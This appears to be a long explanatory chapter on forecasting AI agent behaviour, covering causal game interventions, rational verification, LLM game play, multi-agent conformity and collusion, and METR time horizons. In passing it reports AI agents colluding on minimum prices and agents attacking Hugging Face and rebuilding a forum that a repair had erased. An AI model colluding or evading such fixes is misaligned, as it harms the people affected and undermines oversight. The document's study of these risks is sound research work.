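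Fox works through two other interventions. In one, the government forces a worker to study without the firm's knowledge. If nobody studied before, the firm's policy towards graduates could be anything, so the worker's average payoff could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. In the other, a lottery sends half of all workers to university. The firm knows this and hires everyone, so workers average 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25.

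### Interventions that only some agents see

Some agents may know about a change while others do not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cover this and proves that any intervention can be built from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable.

The paper also gives an example of a reward that backfires, using the prisoner's dilemma. If Alice and Bob both cooperate, each gets one year in jail. If both defect, each gets two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, for a total of four years. Now someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation becomes a second equilibrium in the game as Alice sees it. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to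 cooperate or defect, while Bob still defects, their total averages 4.5 years, half a year more than without the reward.

The result depends on the coin toss. Alice would go free by defecting against a cooperative Bob anyway, so cooperating gains her nothing and risks five years in prison. A cautious Alice would keep defecting, and the reward would have no effect.

Other interventions make behaviour easier to predict. In the job market, suppose the government hides degrees from the firm, which removes the arrow from studying to hiring. The firm must then treat all applicants alike. In the only equilibrium left, it hires them all, so nobody has a reason to study.

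Mishra and colleagues suggest a strict test, under which an intervention helps only if the worst equilibrium after it is at least as good as the best one before. The secret ban fails this test, but hiding degrees passes it for both sides, since workers are certain to get 5 (previously their best case) and the firm still gets 0.5.

Announcing a policy in advance is also an intervention. In an example that Mishra and colleagues take from earlier work, one agent commits to an action that would normally be a mistake. This changes the other agent's response, which raises the first agent's payoff from 2 to 3.

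### What the computation costs

The job market example can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic because each agent decides once. Agents that run for days make many decisions, and their owners have requirements for the whole run, such as that the agent never overspends or that every customer eventually gets an answer. Computer scientists write such requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds terms like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

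*Model checking* is an established technique for testing whether a system meets a requirement of this kind on every possible run. *Rational verification* is the counterpart for systems of self-interested agents. It covers only the runs that could occur when the agents' policies form an equilibrium, and tests whether the requirement holds in at least one of them or in all of them.

Finding out which runs are rational takes a huge amount of computation, even though it leaves fewer runs to check. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) explains that checking a requirement against the rational runs is 2EXPTIME-complete when the requirement and the agents' goals can be any statements in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how a system behaves over time. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of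 steps that grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), where n reflects the size of the problem's description. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case.

Suppose a computer does a billion steps a second and a problem of size n takes exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps. Size 5 takes about four seconds, size 6 takes 585 years, and size 7 takes about 10²² years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish size 6 in seven months but would still need about 10¹⁹ years for size 7.

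The worst cases are atypical, and software for rational verification exists. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment). The user describes each agent's available moves and goal, then adds a requirement. EVE checks whether the system has an equilibrium and whether the requirement holds in some or all of its equilibria. It can also construct policies that form an equilibrium.

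One test of EVE involves computers that hold copies of the same data. Each computer alternates between serving clients and swapping updates with the others, and its goal is to keep swapping updates forever. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one computer also keeps serving clients. It took 0.02 seconds to establish that an equilibrium exists with two computers, and about 78 minutes with eight. Checking whether some equilibrium met a given requirement took about 11 minutes with six computers and did not finish within the two-hour limit with seven. EVE still generally outperformed the two rival tools. For comparison, about 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

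The problem is much easier to solve when agents' goals are restricted. Gutierrez and colleagues study goals written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic whose formulas have the form "if these things keep happening, those things will keep happening", such as "if the mill keeps restocking, the bakery keeps getting flour". When the goals and the requirement both take this form and the number of agents is fixed, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When the goals are in GR(1) but the requirement is in full linear temporal logic, solving the problem takes a polynomial amount of memory, as ordinary model checking does.

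Bounds such as "never offer more than 450 dollars" do not fit this form directly, because it covers only what keeps happening forever, and that does not depend on any single event. A modeller can add a marker to the model that switches on at the first excessive offer and stays on. The requirement is then that the marker keeps being off.

Private information is a more serious obstacle. EVE assumes that every agent sees everything and that none acts at random, so it could not represent the job market. When there are more than two agents and they see different things, rational verification for temporal-logic goals becomes *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. The job market avoids this problem because it has only two agents and two decisions.

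An owner usually wants to check one agent rather than a whole system. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) fixes the policy of one agent and examines whether it meets its requirement against every rational response by the others. The difficulty depends heavily on what the others want. If they want a high long-run average payoff, the problem is hard but solvable. If each wants to avoid ever running out of some resource, such as fuel or money, the problem is undecidable. A search will eventually find a failure if there is one (at least when "rational" means playing a Nash equilibrium), but no method can always confirm that there is none.

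A policy can also pass this check trivially, because if the other agents have no rational response to it, there is no response against which it could fail. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) calls this problem the "temptation of chaos". It arises only in certain games with average payoffs, and only under subgame perfection. Brice and colleagues address it by checking the policy against responses that are as close to rational as possible.

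Causal games are similarly hard to compute with. The general method for working out interventions that only some agents see is intractable, and Mishra and colleagues expect such methods to be practical only with few agents, few actions and diagrams with a simple enough structure. But the diagrams can reveal parts of a game that can be solved separately. Fox reports that in the best case this makes finding an equilibrium exponentially faster.

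### Whether language models play rationally

These methods describe an agent by its goal instead of its inner workings. Brice and colleagues argue that this suits people and complex robots, whose objectives may be easier to state than their behaviour. The same argument applies to language models, since people can enter a goal such as "keep buying flour" into EVE but not a model's billions of numbers. The approach works only if the agent pursues the stated goal well and that goal is its real one, which people may have to infer from its behaviour.

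In some games the best models now pursue their goals very well. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played against exact equilibrium policies on 27 games, and the frontier models broke even. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal action 99 per cent of the time, while most other frontier models did so between 87 and 95 per cent of the time on the hardest games.

However, no model randomised in the proportions that the equilibrium requires. This did the models little harm in those games, but it can make a forecast wrong. In the job market's mixed equilibrium, hard workers study half the time. If they all studied every time, each would still be making a best response. But then only lazy workers would lack degrees, so a firm that noticed would stop hiring non-graduates. The lazy workers would then start studying too, moving the market to the equilibrium where everyone studies.

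Models are also less dependable when a game has several equilibria. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research suggesting that more capable models play more deterministically and closer to equilibrium. It also cites a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which a capable model did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but badly in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places.

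Instructions can change which rationality relation fits. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that most models can play a best response if the prompt explicitly asks for one. When the prompt instead told agents to maximise their own utility over several rounds, and added that one agent's gain need not be another's loss, they tried to maximise the group's total and did not move towards Nash equilibria. Two such agents in the job market would choose no studying and universal hiring, which gives them 5.5 in total, over universal studying, which gives them 4. Assuming that agents maximise their combined payoff, rather than their own, would remove the ambiguity, but the forecaster would have to know what the prompt said.

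The forecaster would also have to know which model was playing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were alike when competing, but how much they cooperated varied between developers and between generations of models. A forecast that depends on how much a model cooperates could therefore fail after a routine upgrade.

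There is some theoretical support for expecting equilibrium play in the long run. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games if they learn to predict the others' actions from past play and respond well to those predictions. The result is little help in predicting a one-off deal, and a forecaster cannot use it to tell in advance which equilibrium the agents will reach.

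Nash equilibrium is therefore a reasonable first guess for capable models in competitive games, but a poor one in games where players do better by cooperating. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the best current predictions of powerful AI as combining extrapolation from existing models with calculations of equilibria and of what agents with limited computing power would do. It also raises the question of which equilibrium concepts suit AI systems, since they may be able to make commitments that people cannot.

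Unlike a human player, an AI agent may face copies of itself. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests 13 models in one-off games without communication, telling each model only that the other players are running the same model. In two-player games, two frontier models consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium, and in several types of game they came close to the best joint result. Most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, achieved only partial gains. In team games with four or more interchangeable agents, performance fell substantially, especially when each agent had many possible actions.

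## Many agents: why testing each one does not tell you what the group will do

Two agents can each behave correctly when tested alone and still fail when they interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with two language models that had to let emergency vehicles through. They trained one on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which tell them to pull over to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

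Each model had learned a different one of the driving game's two equilibria. Training that suited each model to its own country made the two perform much worse together.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls behaviour *emergent* if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody could deduce it by studying each part alone. The paper adds that a system can behave badly even when every part behaves well. The driving failure is a mild case, because anyone could have predicted it by reading both sets of rules, though not by testing one model at a time.

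### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together, as the two drivers did. *Conflict* happens when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. This broad sense covers overfishing as well as war. *Collusion* happens when agents that were meant to compete or work independently cooperate instead, as when sellers in an Anthropic experiment agreed on minimum prices.

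Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark called GovSim as an example of conflict. In it, groups of language-model agents fish a shared lake, graze a common pasture or limit pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. An agent alone on the lake has no competitors, so a solo test would not have exposed the problem. They also describe an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everybody had one, there would be no tables left.

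More capable agents will probably miscoordinate less, since they are better at communicating and predicting what others will do. But the same skills could make conflict and collusion worse.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security weaknesses. Three of them make a group's behaviour especially hard to forecast. Network effects mean a small change in one agent, or in who talks to whom, can greatly change what the group does. Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another, which can create feedback loops. Emergent agency means a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.

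### Counting the combinations

Suppose ten agents each choose one of five actions. Someone who tests every action of every agent separately needs 10 × 5 = 50 trials. But the group has

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

joint actions, and trying each for one second would take 113 days. With twenty agents there are about 95 trillion, which would take three million years. Testing the agents in pairs is a cheap compromise. Ten agents form 45 pairs with 25 joint actions each, or 1,125 trials. This would catch a failure like the one on the road, but not one that needs three agents.

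A group becomes hard to predict when it matters who does what and when each agent's choice depends on the choices of the rest. A large number of combinations is not enough on its own. If the agents ignore one another and their actions don't interact, the original 50 trials are enough. If the agents are interchangeable, so that only the number choosing each action matters, the 9,765,625 cases shrink to 1,001.

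### Eighty agents and a fantasy game

Software projects have both of these features, because one programmer's change can break another's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic ran the test with five of its models and tracked how many *pull requests* (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents had merged by the end, and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents.

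The share of pull requests that were merged fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The pull requests often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them.

Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their proposals, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while sharing a fair amount of code. A high merge rate is therefore not enough to show that agents work well together.

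Anthropic also varied the instructions, giving some groups a list of teams to form and others a chief executive whose assignments everyone had to accept. Neither made much difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, so the figures measure how smoothly the agents worked and are weak evidence of whether the work was worth doing.

Groups can also do better than their members would separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, while agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code found 21. The comparison favours the group, which used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere. Within the code assigned to the independent agents, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the computation used. But only 12 flaws appeared on both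 lists. The agents in the group had built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, so the independent agents' results were a poor basis for predicting what the group would find.

### Thirty copies with one idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, agents had to build something impressive, and more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light.

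This sameness makes a single agent easier to predict. After watching a few copies name their branches, an observer could make a good guess at the name the next copy would choose. But copies of a model also share its mistakes, as Anderson pointed out.

Suppose thirty bakeries use agents to order flour from one mill, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of doubling its order when it hears a rumour of a shortage. The mill can handle ten double orders. If the agents decide independently, three of them double their orders on average, and the chance that more than ten do so is about 1 in 11,000. If the agents are perfect copies that have heard the same rumour, either all of them double their orders or none does. The average is still three, but the mill runs out one time in ten. Tests of single agents would give the same 10 per cent in both cases, so the mill could not use them to tell which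 risk it faced.

Something similar happened when Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Requesting often is a sensible policy for one agent on a quiet system, but it fails when every agent adopts it.

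Anthropic's agents shared a model and near-identical instructions, and those that chose the branch name had also started at the same time. Real agents will probably vary more, because agents working for different owners would have different histories and often different models. Anthropic still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. It suggests giving them a central forum where they can agree on rules, though whether this works depends on the model and its instructions. In one of its tests, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

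### A thousand agents and two meaningless letters

Copies that start from different positions can also become alike by watching one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". They then picked one agent at a time, showed it the others' current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, were not told to agree, and gained nothing by agreeing.

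Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority, in a way that a single formula describes. Let m be the lead of the first opinion, meaning its supporters minus the other side's, divided by the size of the group. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. Physicists use the same formula for the atoms in a magnet, each of which tends to line up with the rest.

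Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent has a 77 per cent chance of picking that opinion. This is more than the opinion's current 60 per cent share, so its lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the chance is 55 per cent and the lead tends to shrink. The turning point between growing and shrinking is at β = 1.

Unanimity requires a stronger force, because even when everyone agrees, each agent still has a chance of roughly e^(−2β) of picking the other opinion. A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at a time. That number drops below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

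For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which agreement became practically unreachable. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold even at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. When the researchers let groups split after failing to agree, 150 agents running Llama 3 70B kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

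All ten models tested are now old, and the evidence is thinner for the largest groups, since GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. The 2024 version of the paper also reports that the formula did not fit GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities, but De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model followed it, according to Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

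The meaningless options are a more serious limitation. There is no right answer, reward or consequence, so an agent loses nothing by following the crowd. As Öz points out, real cooperation would also require agents to divide work, understand what others know and resist a majority that is wrong. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the simple formula no longer described their choices.

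### Groups that settle against their members' leanings

A follow-up study used options that mean something. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a second number to the formula:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. With β at 2 and h at 0.1, an agent that sees an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. But if only 10 per cent of the group holds that opinion at the start, the next agent has a 6 per cent chance of picking it, so support shrinks further and settles at around 3.5 per cent. Almost every agent then holds the opinion it would have been less likely to choose in an evenly divided group. If h is 0.5 and the group starts from the same 10 per cent, the next agent's chance of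 picking the first opinion is 23 per cent, so support grows and the group moves to the opinion the model is biased towards.

Groups of real models sometimes settled on the opinion they leaned towards and sometimes got stuck on the other one. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. But when 90 per cent started on biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels moved to renewable energy from any starting point. The researchers estimated that groups could get stuck against their own leaning on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma and about 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

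The researchers call such groups "misaligned", which here means only that a group has settled against its own leaning. The opinion it settles on may be harmless or even correct.

Outside agents can push a group into this state. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. Two groups with identical members can therefore hold opposite opinions because of agents that have since left and that no remaining member remembers. The paper describes the number of added agents needed as small, but in this example they made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group.

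Agents also follow a majority that is plainly wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes another follow-up in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models were right every time when alone, but they began to choose the wrong line when told that a group of other participants had chosen it. They did so more often if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than if they were described as "kids" or "chatbots".

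### When a group is best modelled as one agent

People often treat a group as a single agent, as when they say that a country wants something. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for when this is justified. A group counts as a *collective agent* if its behaviour can be correctly predicted by modelling it as one agent that rationally pursues one goal. The model must also predict what happens after an intervention. Changing the detailed system and then summarising the result should give the same answer as making the matching change in the single-agent model.

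Their main example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high estimate and the critic for an accurate one, so neither pursues the reward itself.

Suppose the actor picks offers for flour and the reward is the money saved. If a low offer saves 30 dollars and a high one saves 10, an accurate critic rates the low offer higher and the actor picks it. If conditions change so that the high offer saves more, the critic's estimates change and the actor switches. The pair behaves like one agent whose goal is to save money, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is valid for a simple system of this kind. Analysing the two parts separately is misleading, because a standard method for finding incentives suggests that neither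 part has an incentive to influence its environment, although the system as a whole does.

A model that treats the actor and critic as one money-saving agent correctly predicts the effects of only some interventions. If somebody froze the critic's estimates before conditions changed, the actor would keep making the low offer, and a forecaster using this model would be wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Their baseline prediction was that pollution would stay the same.

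| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first two methods combine the citizens' preferences into something that behaves like a single preference. Under a random dictator, a country's choice depends on which citizen is drawn, and treating the country as one agent was worse than assuming no change. The same citizens can therefore form a collective agent under one set of rules but not under another.

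Almost anything can be modelled as a single agent if the goal is vague enough. Even a light switch can be described as "believing" that somebody wants light. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the agent's behaviour to change when its circumstances change. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a collective agent in this sense if each member's policy stays the same whatever happens around it.

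It is hard to say whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would pass the test. They shared a project, divided the work, and soon replaced the message board that OpenAI's repair had erased. A single determined attacker would have done the same, but so would many separate agents that were each stuck on an impossible task and looking for help. To tell these apart, a forecaster would need to see how the agents responded to other changes, such as giving half of them solvable tasks.

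### Groups that are easier to predict than their members

Some groups are more predictable than the agents in them. The simplest case is a group whose members act independently. If 1,000 agents each toss a fair coin, nobody can predict any one toss, but the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95 per cent of the time.

Interaction can also make a group predictable. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the game continues until the whole group uses one word or time runs out. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the group's chance of settling on "African" depended on its size.

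| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (to three significant figures) |

A few lucky early matches can determine the outcome in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and the models' shared tendencies determine it.

This result differs from the finding that large groups cannot agree because the effect of size depends on how agents meet and what they gain. The agents choosing between "k" and "z" saw everyone's opinion and had no reason to agree, while the agents here met in pairs and scored points for matching.

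Flint and colleagues found that an agent's first choice, made before it had met any others, poorly predicted what its group would settle on. Four models had nearly identical initial leanings between "her" and "his", yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. A full record of how an agent responds to others did predict the result. For each model and pair of words, the researchers measured the probability of each choice after each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. The results closely matched those of groups in which the language model made every choice itself.

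De Marzo's two studies support the same approach. In the one with meaningful opinions, the researchers estimated β and h from single agents' choices and used them to predict which groups would stay stuck. When they started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side, the predictions were largely right. These results suggest that testing how one model responds to others can reveal a great deal about what a population will do. De Marzo told Dolan that evaluating models one at a time reveals little about this, which is true when the model is tested without others to respond to.

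The approach worked in groups of identical agents with two options, where any agent could meet or see any other. A table of responses would be far larger for agents that write software or negotiate in prose, and a mixed group would need a separate table for each model. Flint and colleagues also found exceptions in their own game, where large groups running Meta's Llama 3.1 often never settled on either word when choosing between "old" and "young".

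The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The favoured word could also change with group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A developer who tested groups of up to five would have predicted the wrong word for every larger group.

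## Long runs: how behaviour becomes harder to foresee with time

Even a single agent becomes harder to predict the longer it works. Suppose the bakery lets its agent manage the flour supply for a month instead of placing one order at a time. The agent now has to check stock, ask for quotes, haggle, pay and arrange deliveries. If the month takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of an error-free month is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

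### How errors add up

A run ten times as long needs about a tenth of the error rate to keep the same odds.

| Reliability per step | No errors in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures depend heavily on errors being independent. If the agent misreads its instructions one month in a hundred and gets every step wrong that month, but makes no errors in the other months, its average reliability per step is still 99 per cent, yet 99 months in 100 are flawless. An agent that makes exactly one error every month also averages 99 per cent, but it never has a flawless month. An owner who knows only the average can't tell whether the chance of a flawless month is 0 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between.

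The chance of a good month also depends on whether the agent can recover from its errors. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any damage, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But some steps cannot be undone, and if ten of the hundred are irreversible payments, the chance falls to 83 per cent.

Unnoticed errors can spread. If the agent records twelve tonnes in the storeroom when there are only two, it may order too little for weeks, and each order will look sensible to someone who reads the same record.

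### What a time horizon measures

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, also publishes the best-known measurements of how demanding a task AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time humans need.

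A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up. By that standard, a month of routine flour orders is a short task done many times, though a bakery still has to worry about every order.

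The latest measurements came out on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

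Progress this fast is hard to forecast even for specialists. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the leading horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she conceded, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), that this looked far too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

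The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that their human completion times are mostly estimates. Errors in these estimates affect the horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the AIs, so a tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

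For a principal, the bigger problem is that the horizon assumes a success rate of only 50 per cent. Few bakeries would accept an agent that fails half the time. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of 2 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

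Real failures don't follow that simple rule. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 137 minutes, and METR ran it six times each on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64. So whether it failed depended heavily on the task. An owner who gives an agent the same job repeatedly can learn from a few trials which group the job belongs to, but this helps less when every job is new.

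The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and an automatic check. Agents do worse when the work is messy or a person judges the result. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own use, and its staff judged none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated how far time horizons on METR's chart exceed those for real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data on its own employees' work and 9 minutes in Google's. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are rough, because Naam compares different tasks and derived the long horizons from general capability scores, not METR's tests. Even so,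 with a gap this large, a horizon of a working week on METR's chart does not imply a week of dependable work in an office.

### Errors with and without a pattern

Time horizons concern how often an agent fails, but predicting the agent also requires knowing whether it fails in the same way each time. Suppose the bakery needs ten tonnes of flour. One agent always orders twelve, while another orders eight half the time and twelve the other half. Both are always two tonnes out, but the owner can predict the first agent's mistake and correct for it by asking for eight.

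Statisticians separate these cases by splitting an agent's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the agent's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Each agent's average squared error is 4, which comes entirely from bias for the agent that always orders twelve and entirely from variance for the other. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the consistent agent and 1 for the erratic one. An agent that orders eleven or thirteen tonnes with equal probability has an average squared error of 5, of which 1 comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.2.

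Researchers gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, software repair tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance across attempts.

Longer reasoning may simply reflect a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the attempts at a single question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were markedly less consistent. This inconsistency seems to be linked to long runs themselves or to whatever leads a model to produce them. The two can't be separated in this experiment because the researchers did not choose which attempts would be long.

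More capable models did not reliably make more consistent errors. In a family of open models, the larger ones erred more consistently on easy questions but slightly less consistently on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Their total error still fell, so a more capable model may fail less often but in ways that are harder to predict.

For a cleaner test of long runs, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. During training, the models predicted each step from a point the program had reached, but in testing they continued from wherever their own last step had ended. Every model's errors became more incoherent as the run went on. Making the models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

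Averaging helps when it is possible. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers cut it to about a thirty-second. But the bakery's agent can't place 32 orders and average them, because the mill would fill every one.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That conclusion fits the tasks they studied, which all had a well-defined target. They accept that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are an example. Hundreds of them joined the same attack, so their behaviour was not scattered, even though an observer would have found it bizarre.

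### What short tests miss

The downhill-walking models also show why an agent that does well on short tests may not do well on long runs. A short test starts the agent in a situation the tester chose. After a hundred steps, the agent's own earlier steps have put it in a situation that perhaps no tester thought of.

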